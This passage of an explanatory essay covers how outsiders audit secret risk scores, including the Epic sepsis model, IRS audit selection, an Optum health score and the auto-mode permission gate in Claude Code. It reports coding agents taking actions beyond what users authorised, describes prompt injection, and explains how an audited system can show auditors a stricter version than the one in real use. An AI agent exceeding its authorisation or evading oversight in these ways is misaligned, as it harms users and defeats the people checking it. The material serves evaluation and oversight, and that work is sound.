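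(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. The bound is 1% after 300 clean cases, which allows 950 unauthorised actions among the 95,000, ten times what the company predicted, and 0.1% after 3,000 clean cases, which allows 95.

It would be unfair, though, to demand 3,000 clean cases. At the claimed rate of 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 contains three unauthorised actions on average, and an accurate gate would produce none only about 5% of the time. The auditor needs a tolerance, meaning a number of harmful cases at which to object. When harms are rare and independent, the chance of finding exactly k of them is close to the Poisson formula:

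P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

Here λ is the expected number, which is 3 at the claimed rate and 9 if the true rate is three times as high. If the auditor objects at seven or more, an accurate gate fails the test about 3% of the time, and a gate with triple the claimed rate fails about 79% of the time. Bank supervisors use a similar rule when they count how often a bank's losses exceed its model's forecast.

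| Sample | Object at | False alarm, true rate 0.1% | Detection, true rate 0.2% | Detection, true rate 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6 or more | 8% | 55% | 88% |
| 3,000 | 7 or more | 3% | 39% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 17 or more | 3% | 78% | over 99% |

A sample of 3,000 is therefore a reasonable test for a tripled rate, but a gate that lets through twice as many unauthorised actions as the company claims would usually pass. The company and the auditor should agree on the cutoff before drawing the sample, because once they see the result, each will be tempted to prefer a cutoff that favours its own side.

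Labelling mistakes matter more here than in the high tier. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless action in 1,000 unauthorised, they add about three false findings to the three true ones expected at the claimed rate. With six findings expected, an accurate gate fails the seven-or-more rule 39% of the time. A second reviewer should check every apparent finding. Reviewers can also miss unauthorised actions, so the auditor should send some of the apparently clean cases back for another review.

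Labeling 3,000 actions at five minutes each takes 250 hours, and the company's reviewers normally see only 500 actions a month. Spreading the sample over six months would reduce the monthly workload, provided the company did not change the score in the meantime. Labeling the sample also takes reviewers' time away from cases that are more likely to be harmful. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same difficulty. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of how the IRS selects tax returns to audit, lists finding unpaid tax and estimating the amount across the whole population as goals that may conflict.

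### Combining samples of different sizes

Labels from different tiers can't simply go into one pile, because the reviewers have looked at some tiers far more closely than others. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting each labelled case as 1 divided by its chance of selection:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here yᵢ is again 1 for an unauthorised action and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the action's probability of being sampled. Suppose reviewers label all 500 high-scoring actions, 900 of the 4,500 in the middle tier and 3,000 of the 95,000 in the low tier.

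| Tier | Labelled | Found unauthorised | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Middle | 900 | 36 | 5 | 180 |
| Low | 3,000 | 9 | 31.7 | 285 |

The reviewers found 245 unauthorised actions among 4,400, an unweighted rate of 5.6%. The weighted estimate is 665 among 100,000, or 0.67%. Only 9 of the 245, or 4%, were in the tier that runs unchecked, but with weights that share is 43%. An auditor who forgot the weights would overstate how common unauthorised actions are and greatly understate the share that escapes review.

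The weighted figure is still uncertain, because each finding in the low tier stands for almost 32 actions. Nine findings are compatible with an expected count between about 4 and 17, so the low tier could contain from 130 to 540 unauthorised actions. Even the bottom of that range is above the 95 the company predicted.

The auditor can reduce the uncertainty by sampling more heavily where harm seems likely, such as just below the threshold, and giving those cases smaller weights. But every action must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If the company exempts some commands from scoring and leaves them out of the list, weighting can't correct for their absence.

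### Planting cases with known answers

The auditor can also create unauthorised actions and see whether the gate stops them. These seeded cases need no labelling. If 0.1% of low-scoring actions are unauthorised, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 to find 300 unauthorised ones, whereas an auditor can plant 300 directly. If 54 of the planted actions pass through, the false-negative rate for that set is 18%, with a 95% range of about 14% to 23%.

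Seeding requires slightly more than a file of scores. The auditor must be able to submit actions or persuade the company to insert them, and needs a safe way to stop any that are approved before they do damage. Seeding can test people as well as software. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers tested human reviewers this way by replacing one permission prompt with a dangerous command.

The result depends on which cases the auditor invents. A gate may catch 300 obvious attempts to delete a database and miss an agent that emails a file to the wrong person. Seeded cases also don't measure how often unauthorised actions occur in normal use, which the random sample estimates. If planted actions look different from real ones, for example because they all come from new accounts, the company can review them more carefully than usual. Copying real incidents and varying the details makes planted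 cases harder to spot. The auditor should plant harmless cases too, since a gate that blocks everything would catch every harmful one.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have tested a secret score this way. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

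In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, meaning a test on patients the developer had not used. They compared scores with outcomes for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of those with sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful cases that a score catches, was therefore 33%, and its false-negative rate was 67%. About one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. The researchers also found poor calibration. They did not need access to the formula for any of these tests.

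Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the gap between Epic's results and the study's to different definitions of when sepsis begins, and criticises Epic's reliance on billing codes as imprecise. Hospitals add billing codes for administrative reasons, and the codes are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. An auditor who accepts a company's outcome labels along with its scores may therefore reproduce the company's figures exactly but learn little about the harm that matters.

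Timing can also inflate a score's accuracy. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so the score may rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis and prescribed them. If the records have reliable times, an outsider can correct for this without the formula by counting only the scores from before the doctor acted.

The first version's accuracy varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* summarises later research that puts its AUC between 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*,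 tested it on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. It caught 14.7% of sepsis cases there, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis. The local training and the clinical definition both address weaknesses that outsiders had found.

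In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently in the background. Epic had given the researchers a range of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version in a video meeting. The comparison is strong evidence of improvement because both versions were tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis.

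The study also shows why a threshold from one site may not suit another. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis with the same product, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital like Michigan's that copied Emory's threshold would miss more cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The other recent test, at a different site, found an AUC of 0.86 and a sensitivity of 62%, and 14.5% of alerts were correct.

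Those figures leave out some patients. On Epic's recommendation, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if the hospital did not yet have a blood count, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. This removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. The model had no usable score for these patients before sepsis began, and counting them as missed lowers its sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. The exclusion may be medically sensible, but an auditor should always ask how many harmful cases a developer's instructions remove from the test.

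Some outcomes were also missing, because the clinical definition required doctors to have taken cultures and given antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counted as not having sepsis. Alerts may also have prompted doctors to order those tests, which would make the model look more accurate. The researchers point out that the rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, and that hospitals had only replaced one alert with another. That makes a large distortion less likely, but it can't reveal cases that doctors missed both before and after the change. Having doctors review the records of a random sample of unflagged patients would have given a better estimate of those cases.

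### The tax authority's audit score

The IRS has such a sample. It audits about one tax return in 190 in a typical year. It keeps its selection methods confidential so that taxpayers can't manipulate their chances of being audited. Many audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. About three quarters of the EITC returns audited for 2014 came from a program called the Dependent Database, which combines rules with secret risk scores and selects returns before anyone looks at them.

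In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied who ended up in this strict tier. They had records of 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,627 ordinary audits. They also had 71,878 audits from 2010 to 2014 for which the IRS had chosen returns at random, with known weights, and checked them almost line by line. The team included IRS and Treasury economists, and the IRS told some members how it selected returns, on condition that they not publish the details. But their main results depend on which returns the IRS audited and what the audits found.

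The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the difference in audit rates in two ways, because one was not enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose the IRS audits 1.2% of Black taxpayers and 0.4% of others, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. Half of all taxpayers have names and neighbourhoods that indicate an 80% chance of being Black, and the other half a 20% chance. The audit rates of the two halves are then 1.04% and 0.56%, a difference of only 0.48 points.

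One method averages the audit rates, counting each person as partly Black and partly not, according to the probability that they are Black. It gives 0.94% and 0.66%, a difference of 0.29 points, which is too small because each average contains many people from the other group. The other method draws a line through the two audit rates and extends it to probabilities of 0% and 100%, which recovers the true difference of 0.8 points. But the line can be too steep and overstate the difference if names and neighbourhoods are also linked to audits in other ways, such as through poverty.

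The researchers used voter records from North Carolina, where many people had stated their race, to confirm that the averaging method underestimated the difference and the line overestimated it. The true difference should therefore lie between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Among people who claimed the EITC, the ratio was between 2.9 and 4.4.

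One possible explanation was that Black claimants underreported more tax. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to test this, because the IRS had selected ordinary audits with the score in question. They estimate that Black claimants were audited at a higher rate than others at every level of underreporting. They then selected the randomly audited returns with the most unpaid tax, to see how audit rates would differ if the IRS chose returns this way. With the same overall number of EITC audits, the rate would have been 0.74% for Black claimants and 1.63% for others. The actual rates were about 3.00% and 1.04%.

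Selecting returns by predicted overclaims of tax credits, instead of by total unpaid tax, produced rates of 2.84% and 1.09%, close to the real ones. The researchers conclude that much of the disparity came from what the IRS had chosen to look for. They inferred this from prediction models they built themselves, and did not publish a test of the secret one. They also tested the selections that the score helped to produce, not whether the score was calibrated. Random audits can miss some underreporting, though the researchers do not expect this to matter much among EITC claimants.

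An early version of the study appeared in January 2023. In May, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited more often than their share of the population would suggest. He said the IRS did not use race in selecting returns, and promised to identify and make changes before the next filing season.

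Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), then found a problem with the outcomes the IRS used to judge its system. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) explains that the main measure was the share of audits that produced no change in the tax owed. If a taxpayer did not answer the IRS's letters, the agency usually disallowed the claim and counted the audit as having found an error. A system could therefore look accurate by selecting people who don't answer letters, and IRS research suggested that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. GAO also found that some of the program's risk scores varied by sex and had not changed since 2001. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which were still open in January 2025.

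The IRS has since moved from taking a fixed number of cases from one group of filings towards choosing the most productive cases as they arrive, according to Treasury's Audit Disparities subcommittee (2024). *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that the IRS had introduced a new scoring model and planned two trials of machine-learning models, one of which had begun. There were no results yet on whether any of these reduced the disparity.

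The number of EITC audits opened by the responsible division fell 53% in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521. Fewer Black taxpayers will face an audit as a result, but if the IRS chose returns the same way as before, Black claimants would still be about three times as likely as others to be audited. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing this disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its selections every year.

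## What can go wrong that scores and outcomes do not show?

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query an AI system cannot audit it rigorously. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, disagrees. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, she writes that an audit should find out whether a system is harming people, and the engineers who repair it should find out why. If she is right, a company can keep its risk formula secret without weakening the audit.

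### Five objections and five replies

Casper and colleagues list five limits of black-box audits, and O'Neil answers each of them.

| Objection to black-box audits | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors pick them by rules of thumb and miss unusual failures. | She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people. |
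| Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately. | True, but an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. |
| Results can mislead, because a system may pass a discrimination test and still reason badly. | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests. |
| Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are unreliable. | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm. |
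| The findings give little help with repairs. | True, but an auditor who also made the repairs would have a conflict of interest. |

O'Neil accepts three of the five points but denies that they matter. She is persuasive about repairs, because an auditor that sells repairs has a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones it can fix.

In her first reply, which matters most, O'Neil assumes that the auditor gets the full historical data. She works with companies that hand over their data or follow her instructions, and with regulators and enforcement agencies that insist companies do so. An auditor with these records has more than black-box access and something closer to outside-the-box access. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and a company that offers an auditor a query interface but no records can't cite O'Neil in its defence.

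O'Neil audits systems that make decisions about large numbers of people, where harm shows up as a pattern in the records. Casper and colleagues worry about general-purpose models that may fail badly on an input nobody has tried, and historical data can't contain a failure that hasn't happened yet. A gate for AI agents can fail in both ways. It may routinely underrate the risk of a common kind of action, and it may also approve a single catastrophic one, such as deleting a company's main database. Auditors can use a random sample to estimate an upper limit on how often the routine failures occur, as long as next month's actions resemble last month's. The sample reveals very little about an event that happens once in ten million actions.

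### A score that predicts the wrong thing

O'Neil uses the treatment of black patients under a score from the health company Optum to show that an audit need not explain a harm. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, is the main study of that score. It does not name the maker, but press reports did. Health systems in the United States use scores of this type for about 200 million people a year, to help choose patients for programmes that offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments.

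The hospital in the study automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th. The score did not use race as an input.

The score looked fair when measured against medical costs. Black patients with a median score went on to have average costs of $5,147, and white patients with the same score had costs of $4,995. But black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients, so the score did not look fair when measured against illness.

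The maker had trained the score to predict cost. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care and to patients' experience of the health system. Because less money goes to black patients who are equally ill, an accurate prediction of cost understates how ill they are. The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

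Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band, keeping each band's enrolment rate, the figure would have been 18.3%. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have raised it to 26.9%. Human review may not make up for a score that measures the wrong thing.

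The researchers got their data through the hospital, a customer of the score's maker. The data included the scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results of 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients. The researchers also knew the score's inputs and what it was trained to predict, and their analysis did not depend on its weights.

Comparing the scores with health records was enough to reveal the harm, which supports O'Neil on one point. But an auditor who had only the scores and the maker's chosen outcome, cost, would have found the scores well calibrated for both groups. With one line of documentation saying that the score predicts cost, the auditor would have known to look for a separate measure of illness. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have this kind of outside-the-box information.

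It also helped with the remedy. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% ranked by the model trained on total cost, and 26.7% of the top 3% ranked by the model trained on chronic conditions. The patients in the chronic-conditions model's top 3% still accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those in the total-cost model's top 3%.

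A gate for agents could fail in the same way if its developer trained it to predict which actions reviewers refuse. Suppose 80 of 1,000 similar actions are unauthorised, and reviewers refuse only 11 of those 80, which is about the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. If they refuse nothing else, the gate learns to score such actions at 1.1%. That score matches the company's records, but the real risk is 8%. An auditor who learns that "harmful" means "refused by a reviewer" knows to have a sample relabelled.

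### Claude Code's auto mode

Test cases can also mislead an auditor, even if everyone agrees on what counts as harm. The best-documented example is auto mode, the automated gate in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic and outsiders have both tested it, with very different results.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers by kind before reviewing any of them. As Anthropic described the design at launch, actions that only read or search run without review, as do those the user has specifically allowed in advance. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which keeps earlier copies. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the use of outside tools, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action.

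The classifier has a fast first stage that gives a yes-or-no answer and tends to block. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons at greater length and makes the final decision. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision goes to a person. If no person is available, the program stops.

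Because the classifier gives a verdict rather than a probability, an auditor can test its error rates but not its calibration. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. To measure false negatives, it used 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to help but gone beyond what the user authorised, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

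The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes unauthorised actions that nobody noticed. The gate may be worse at catching those. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go.

Anthropic also published the error rates of the first stage alone, which a test of the final verdicts would not have revealed. That stage missed 6.6% of the real unauthorised actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage nearly eliminated the false positives but more than doubled the misses. This may be a sensible tradeoff, since users turn off a gate that interrupts them too often, but an auditor should know that the company made it.

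### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported a false-negative rate of 81.0% for the same gate. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 tasks on simulated computer systems, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting services. The user's aim was clear, but the wording often didn't specify exactly which items the agent should change. Each task had a fixed list of the items the agent was authorised to change.

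The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unauthorised. The gate let through 115 of those 142, or 81% (95% range 73.8% to 87.4%). The classifier never reviews one tier of actions, which accounted for 93 of the 253 attempts and 51 of the unauthorised ones. Among the other 160, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unauthorised actions, or 70.3%, so the exemption explains only part of the gate's high miss rate.

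A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44 labels. Reversing the six disputed labels lowers the false-negative rate only to 79.6%. The mix of tasks affects the rate more. One type of task, deleting stored files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the rate would have been 64% (37 of 58).

Ji and colleagues say that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests used different kinds of work. A false-negative rate is an average over different kinds of harmful action:

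false-negative rate = Σ wₖ × mₖ

Here wₖ is the share of harmful actions that are of kind k, and mₖ is the share of those that the gate misses. The table applies one set of miss rates to two mixes of unauthorised actions. The last column uses the proportions from the study by Ji and colleagues. The everyday mix and the 10% miss rate for clear cases are invented.

| Kind of unauthorised action | Missed | Share of everyday mix | Share in Ji and colleagues' test |
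|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, reviewed | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Ambiguous, reviewed | 70% | 8% | 64% |
| Never reviewed | 100% | 2% | 36% |
| All | | 17% missed | 81% missed |

The same gate can produce both results. A customer can't predict its own result from either one, because its result depends on its own mix of actions, which a random sample of its records would show.

Counting actions exempt from review lowers the classifier's false-positive rate but raises its false-negative rate. Ji and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 19.8% over all actions but 31.9% over those the classifier reviewed, because it can't wrongly block an action it never checks. An auditor should ask for both error rates with and without the exempt actions, and should ask how many of the actions behind a figure like Anthropic's 0.4% the classifier reviewed.

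Ji and colleagues also counted how many tasks the agent completed without touching anything it shouldn't, which is closer to what O'Neil wants audits to establish. The agent did this in 29.7% of tasks with no gate and 32.8% with auto mode. The difference is four tasks out of 128, which could easily be chance.

### The evidence from August 2026

Anthropic published more test results when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to paid testers, or 89%, while the testers had refused only 13.6%. Both were tested on the same commands, so a difference in test cases can't explain the gap. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so having them also review those commands would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

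The commands were clearly dangerous, so the 11% miss rate belongs with the easier cases in the table above. If many testers saw the same command, the rate is also less precise than it would be from 1,053 independent trials, because a gate that catches one command will probably catch its copies.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different tasks.

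In a more demanding test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This improvement is good evidence that the classifier had not simply learned to recognise the examples Apollo shared.

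Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined rate includes attacks Anthropic had studied, so the rate on the withheld set alone would be a better guide to new attacks. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Another test shows that a perfect result can be little evidence about a gate. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test agents against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material it reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with auto mode on. But with no gate, the average success rate against its latest models was 0.09%. At that rate, one would expect fewer than one success in 720 attempts even without the gate, so the result is good news about the models but hardly tests what the gate adds.

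### Which parts of the gate are public?

Much of auto mode is public. Anthropic's configuration guide explains how anyone with Claude Code can print all the built-in rules, which are written in ordinary English. It also gives their order of precedence. Some rules block an action whatever the user wants, while others can be overridden by listed exceptions or by a specific instruction from the user. Customers can add rules or replace the built-in ones, and print the set in force. Users can also see which actions the classifier denied.

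Anthropic's guide to permission modes names the default classifier model, Claude Sonnet 5, and explains how to check which model reviewed an action. It warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The model's weights are secret, and Anthropic is moving much of the review to its own servers.

An auditor can learn from the published rules what the gate is supposed to block, but not how the model decides or how often it is wrong. A list of denials leaves out any harmful actions the gate allowed.

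Test results can also become outdated quickly. Anthropic obtained the 17% figure with an older classifier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and has since strengthened the gate. A customer that has rewritten the rules runs a different version again. Anthropic discloses these differences, but an auditor who relied on the 17% figure today would be describing a gate that most customers no longer use.

### When the auditor sees a different system

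A company may also change its system just for the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scams it found. Regulators who searched the library then saw results that made the problem look under control, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisements systematically.

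The system an auditor tests can differ from the one the public uses even when the company did not intend it. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found that TikTok's official data interface did not match what its public interface showed. A company may also update a system during a study without thinking of the researchers. An auditor needs to detect the difference whether or not it is deliberate, because the results describe a system that the public does not use.

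An auditor can't always detect a dishonest company through queries alone. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor who sends all queries through one interface that the company controls. The company knows which queries come from the auditor and what the auditor will calculate. It answers honestly if its real system would pass, and otherwise works out a set of answers that would pass and gives those. An honest company with a better system could have given the same answers, so the auditor can't tell the two companies apart by analysing them.

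If the company runs a stricter version of the gate for the auditor than it normally uses, testing with more planted actions won't correct the estimate. Suppose the hypothetical gate lets 18% of unauthorised actions through in normal use, but the auditor's version lets 5% through. A test with 300 planted actions gives an estimate of about 5%, with a 95% range of 3% to 8%. With 30,000 planted actions, the range would be much narrower but still centred near 5% instead of 18%.

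A company may need to change very few answers. Godinot and colleagues work this out for a fairness test that compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision:

m ≥ (d − ε) × n

Here m is the number of answers the company must change, d is the true gap between the groups, ε is the largest gap the auditor will accept, and n is the number of test cases in the smaller group. With 400 cases divided equally between the groups, a company whose gap is one percentage point too large needs to change only two answers. By similar arithmetic, changing 24 answers on 300 planted actions lowers the gate's apparent false-negative rate from 18% to 10%.

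The auditor can fight back by including cases for which it already knows the real system's answer, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. The chance of catching at least one changed answer is:

1 − (1 − q × m / N)ᵏ

In this formula, N is the total number of test cases, k is the number with known answers, and q is the chance that the company fails to recognise such a case as a check. If 20 of the 300 planted actions have known answers, the auditor has an 81% chance of catching the company that changed 24 answers, provided the company recognises none of the 20 as checks. The chance falls to 56% if the company recognises half of them. For the company that changed two answers out of 400, the chance is about 10%.

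An auditor can make deception harder by hiding which test cases it will check. Godinot and colleagues propose that the company answer many more questions than the auditor will check, before the audit begins. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which ones. The company must therefore falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which gives the auditor more chances to catch it.

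All of these checks need information from outside the audit. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), an auditor must already know something about what a likely set of answers looks like. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes methods that instead assume a company may not change its answer to a query later. This limits what the company can change after the audit, but someone has to enforce the rule. Enforcement is harder for a gate built on a language model, which may give different verdicts on the same action without any deception.

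Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend a second source of answers that the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources need not match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they would disagree if the company were honest. The expected rate of disagreement is:

γ × p + (1 − γ) × (1 − p)

Suppose the sources agree 94.2% of the time when the company is honest, and the auditor compares 127 cases. An honest company would produce about seven disagreements, and one that had changed 10% of its answers would produce about 19. In an experiment on census data with the same rate of agreement, the method used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons and detected manipulation 70% of the time.

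The estimate of p must come from a source other than the company, because the company could understate the match and explain away changed answers as noise. For an agent's gate, that source could be a customer's own logs. The auditor could also submit the same planted actions through both ordinary customer accounts and the official audit interface, then compare the verdicts.

### Which failures need white-box access?

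Most of these failures call for better data and documents, not for the formula.

| Failure | What would reveal it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The score predicts the wrong thing | The definition of the training target, and a separate measure of harm | Data and documents |
| The test cases differ from real use | How the company chose them, and a random sample of real actions | Data and documents |
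| Some actions never receive a score | The list of exemptions, and a complete log | Data and documents |
| The audited system differs from the deployed one | Version records, and answers from a source the company doesn't control | Data and documents, including an outside source |
| The software departs from its description | The code that computes the score | White-box, if the code contains the formula |
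| The score fails on rare inputs that nobody has tried | A search guided by the formula or weights | White-box |

White-box access would have added little in the first case, because a health score's weights show how it combines its inputs but not whether cost is a good measure of illness. It also can't settle the fourth case on its own. An auditor could be studying a formula that customers never use, unless the company can prove that it runs the version it showed.

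Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for rare failures. Suppose a formula gives a dangerously low score to just one combination of 30 yes-or-no inputs. There are about 1.07 billion combinations, so an auditor who tries 3,000 at random has roughly a three in a million chance of finding it. Someone who can read the formula may find it in minutes. If that combination has never occurred, it won't be in the historical data O'Neil relies on.

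An auditor can't find the problem in a neural network just by reading its weights, but can use them to search for inputs that the network scores wrongly. The auditor calculates how small changes to an input would affect the score, and keeps adjusting the input towards a wrong score. Casper and colleagues report that such searches usually find weaknesses in image systems much more effectively than guessing does. The advantage is less consistent for language models, where some black-box methods are competitive. Even so, several of the most effective attacks on closed language models came from running a white-box search on an open model and trying the results on the closed one.

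White-box access can also provide evidence that a score lacks a suspected flaw. An auditor might worry, for example, that a gate is stricter with accounts that look like test accounts. Queries could show that it treats the auditor's examples equally, but other examples might reveal a difference. If the code never uses information about the account, the auditor can rule out such a difference for that version. If the gate is a language model, the auditor could check whether its internal activity distinguishes the two kinds of account. Finding no distinction would be stronger evidence than queries alone, though methods for interpreting models are imperfect.

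Reading the formula is most useful when the score is simple, because a person can then check all of it. But a simple formula is also the easiest trade secret to steal, since an auditor could memorise it. A large language model's weights are harder to take and much harder to understand, so the auditor would mainly use them to run searches, which does not require taking a copy.

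## What must a credit scorer reveal, and to whom?

Lenders have used secret risk scores for decades, and lawmakers have decided some of what the people scored should be told. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must give its main reasons. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of how a company arrived at their score. These rights don't normally include access to the formula, and they don't let people check whether the score predicts defaults accurately.

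### The American denial notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. A lender that refuses credit (an "adverse action") must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender can include its reasons in the notice or, as in the CFPB's *Sample Form C-5* (2022), tell the applicant how to ask for them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer.

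The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious link to repaying a loan, such as the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

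The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties if the lender used a credit report, which is a reporting agency's file on a person's debts and payments. The US Code requires the lender to disclose the credit score it used and to tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The lender must also disclose the key factors that lowered the score. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* requires these in order of importance and limits them to four, but the number of recent credit inquiries must be included if it was a key factor, even if that exceeds the limit.

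The notice below adapts the CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022) to an invented applicant.

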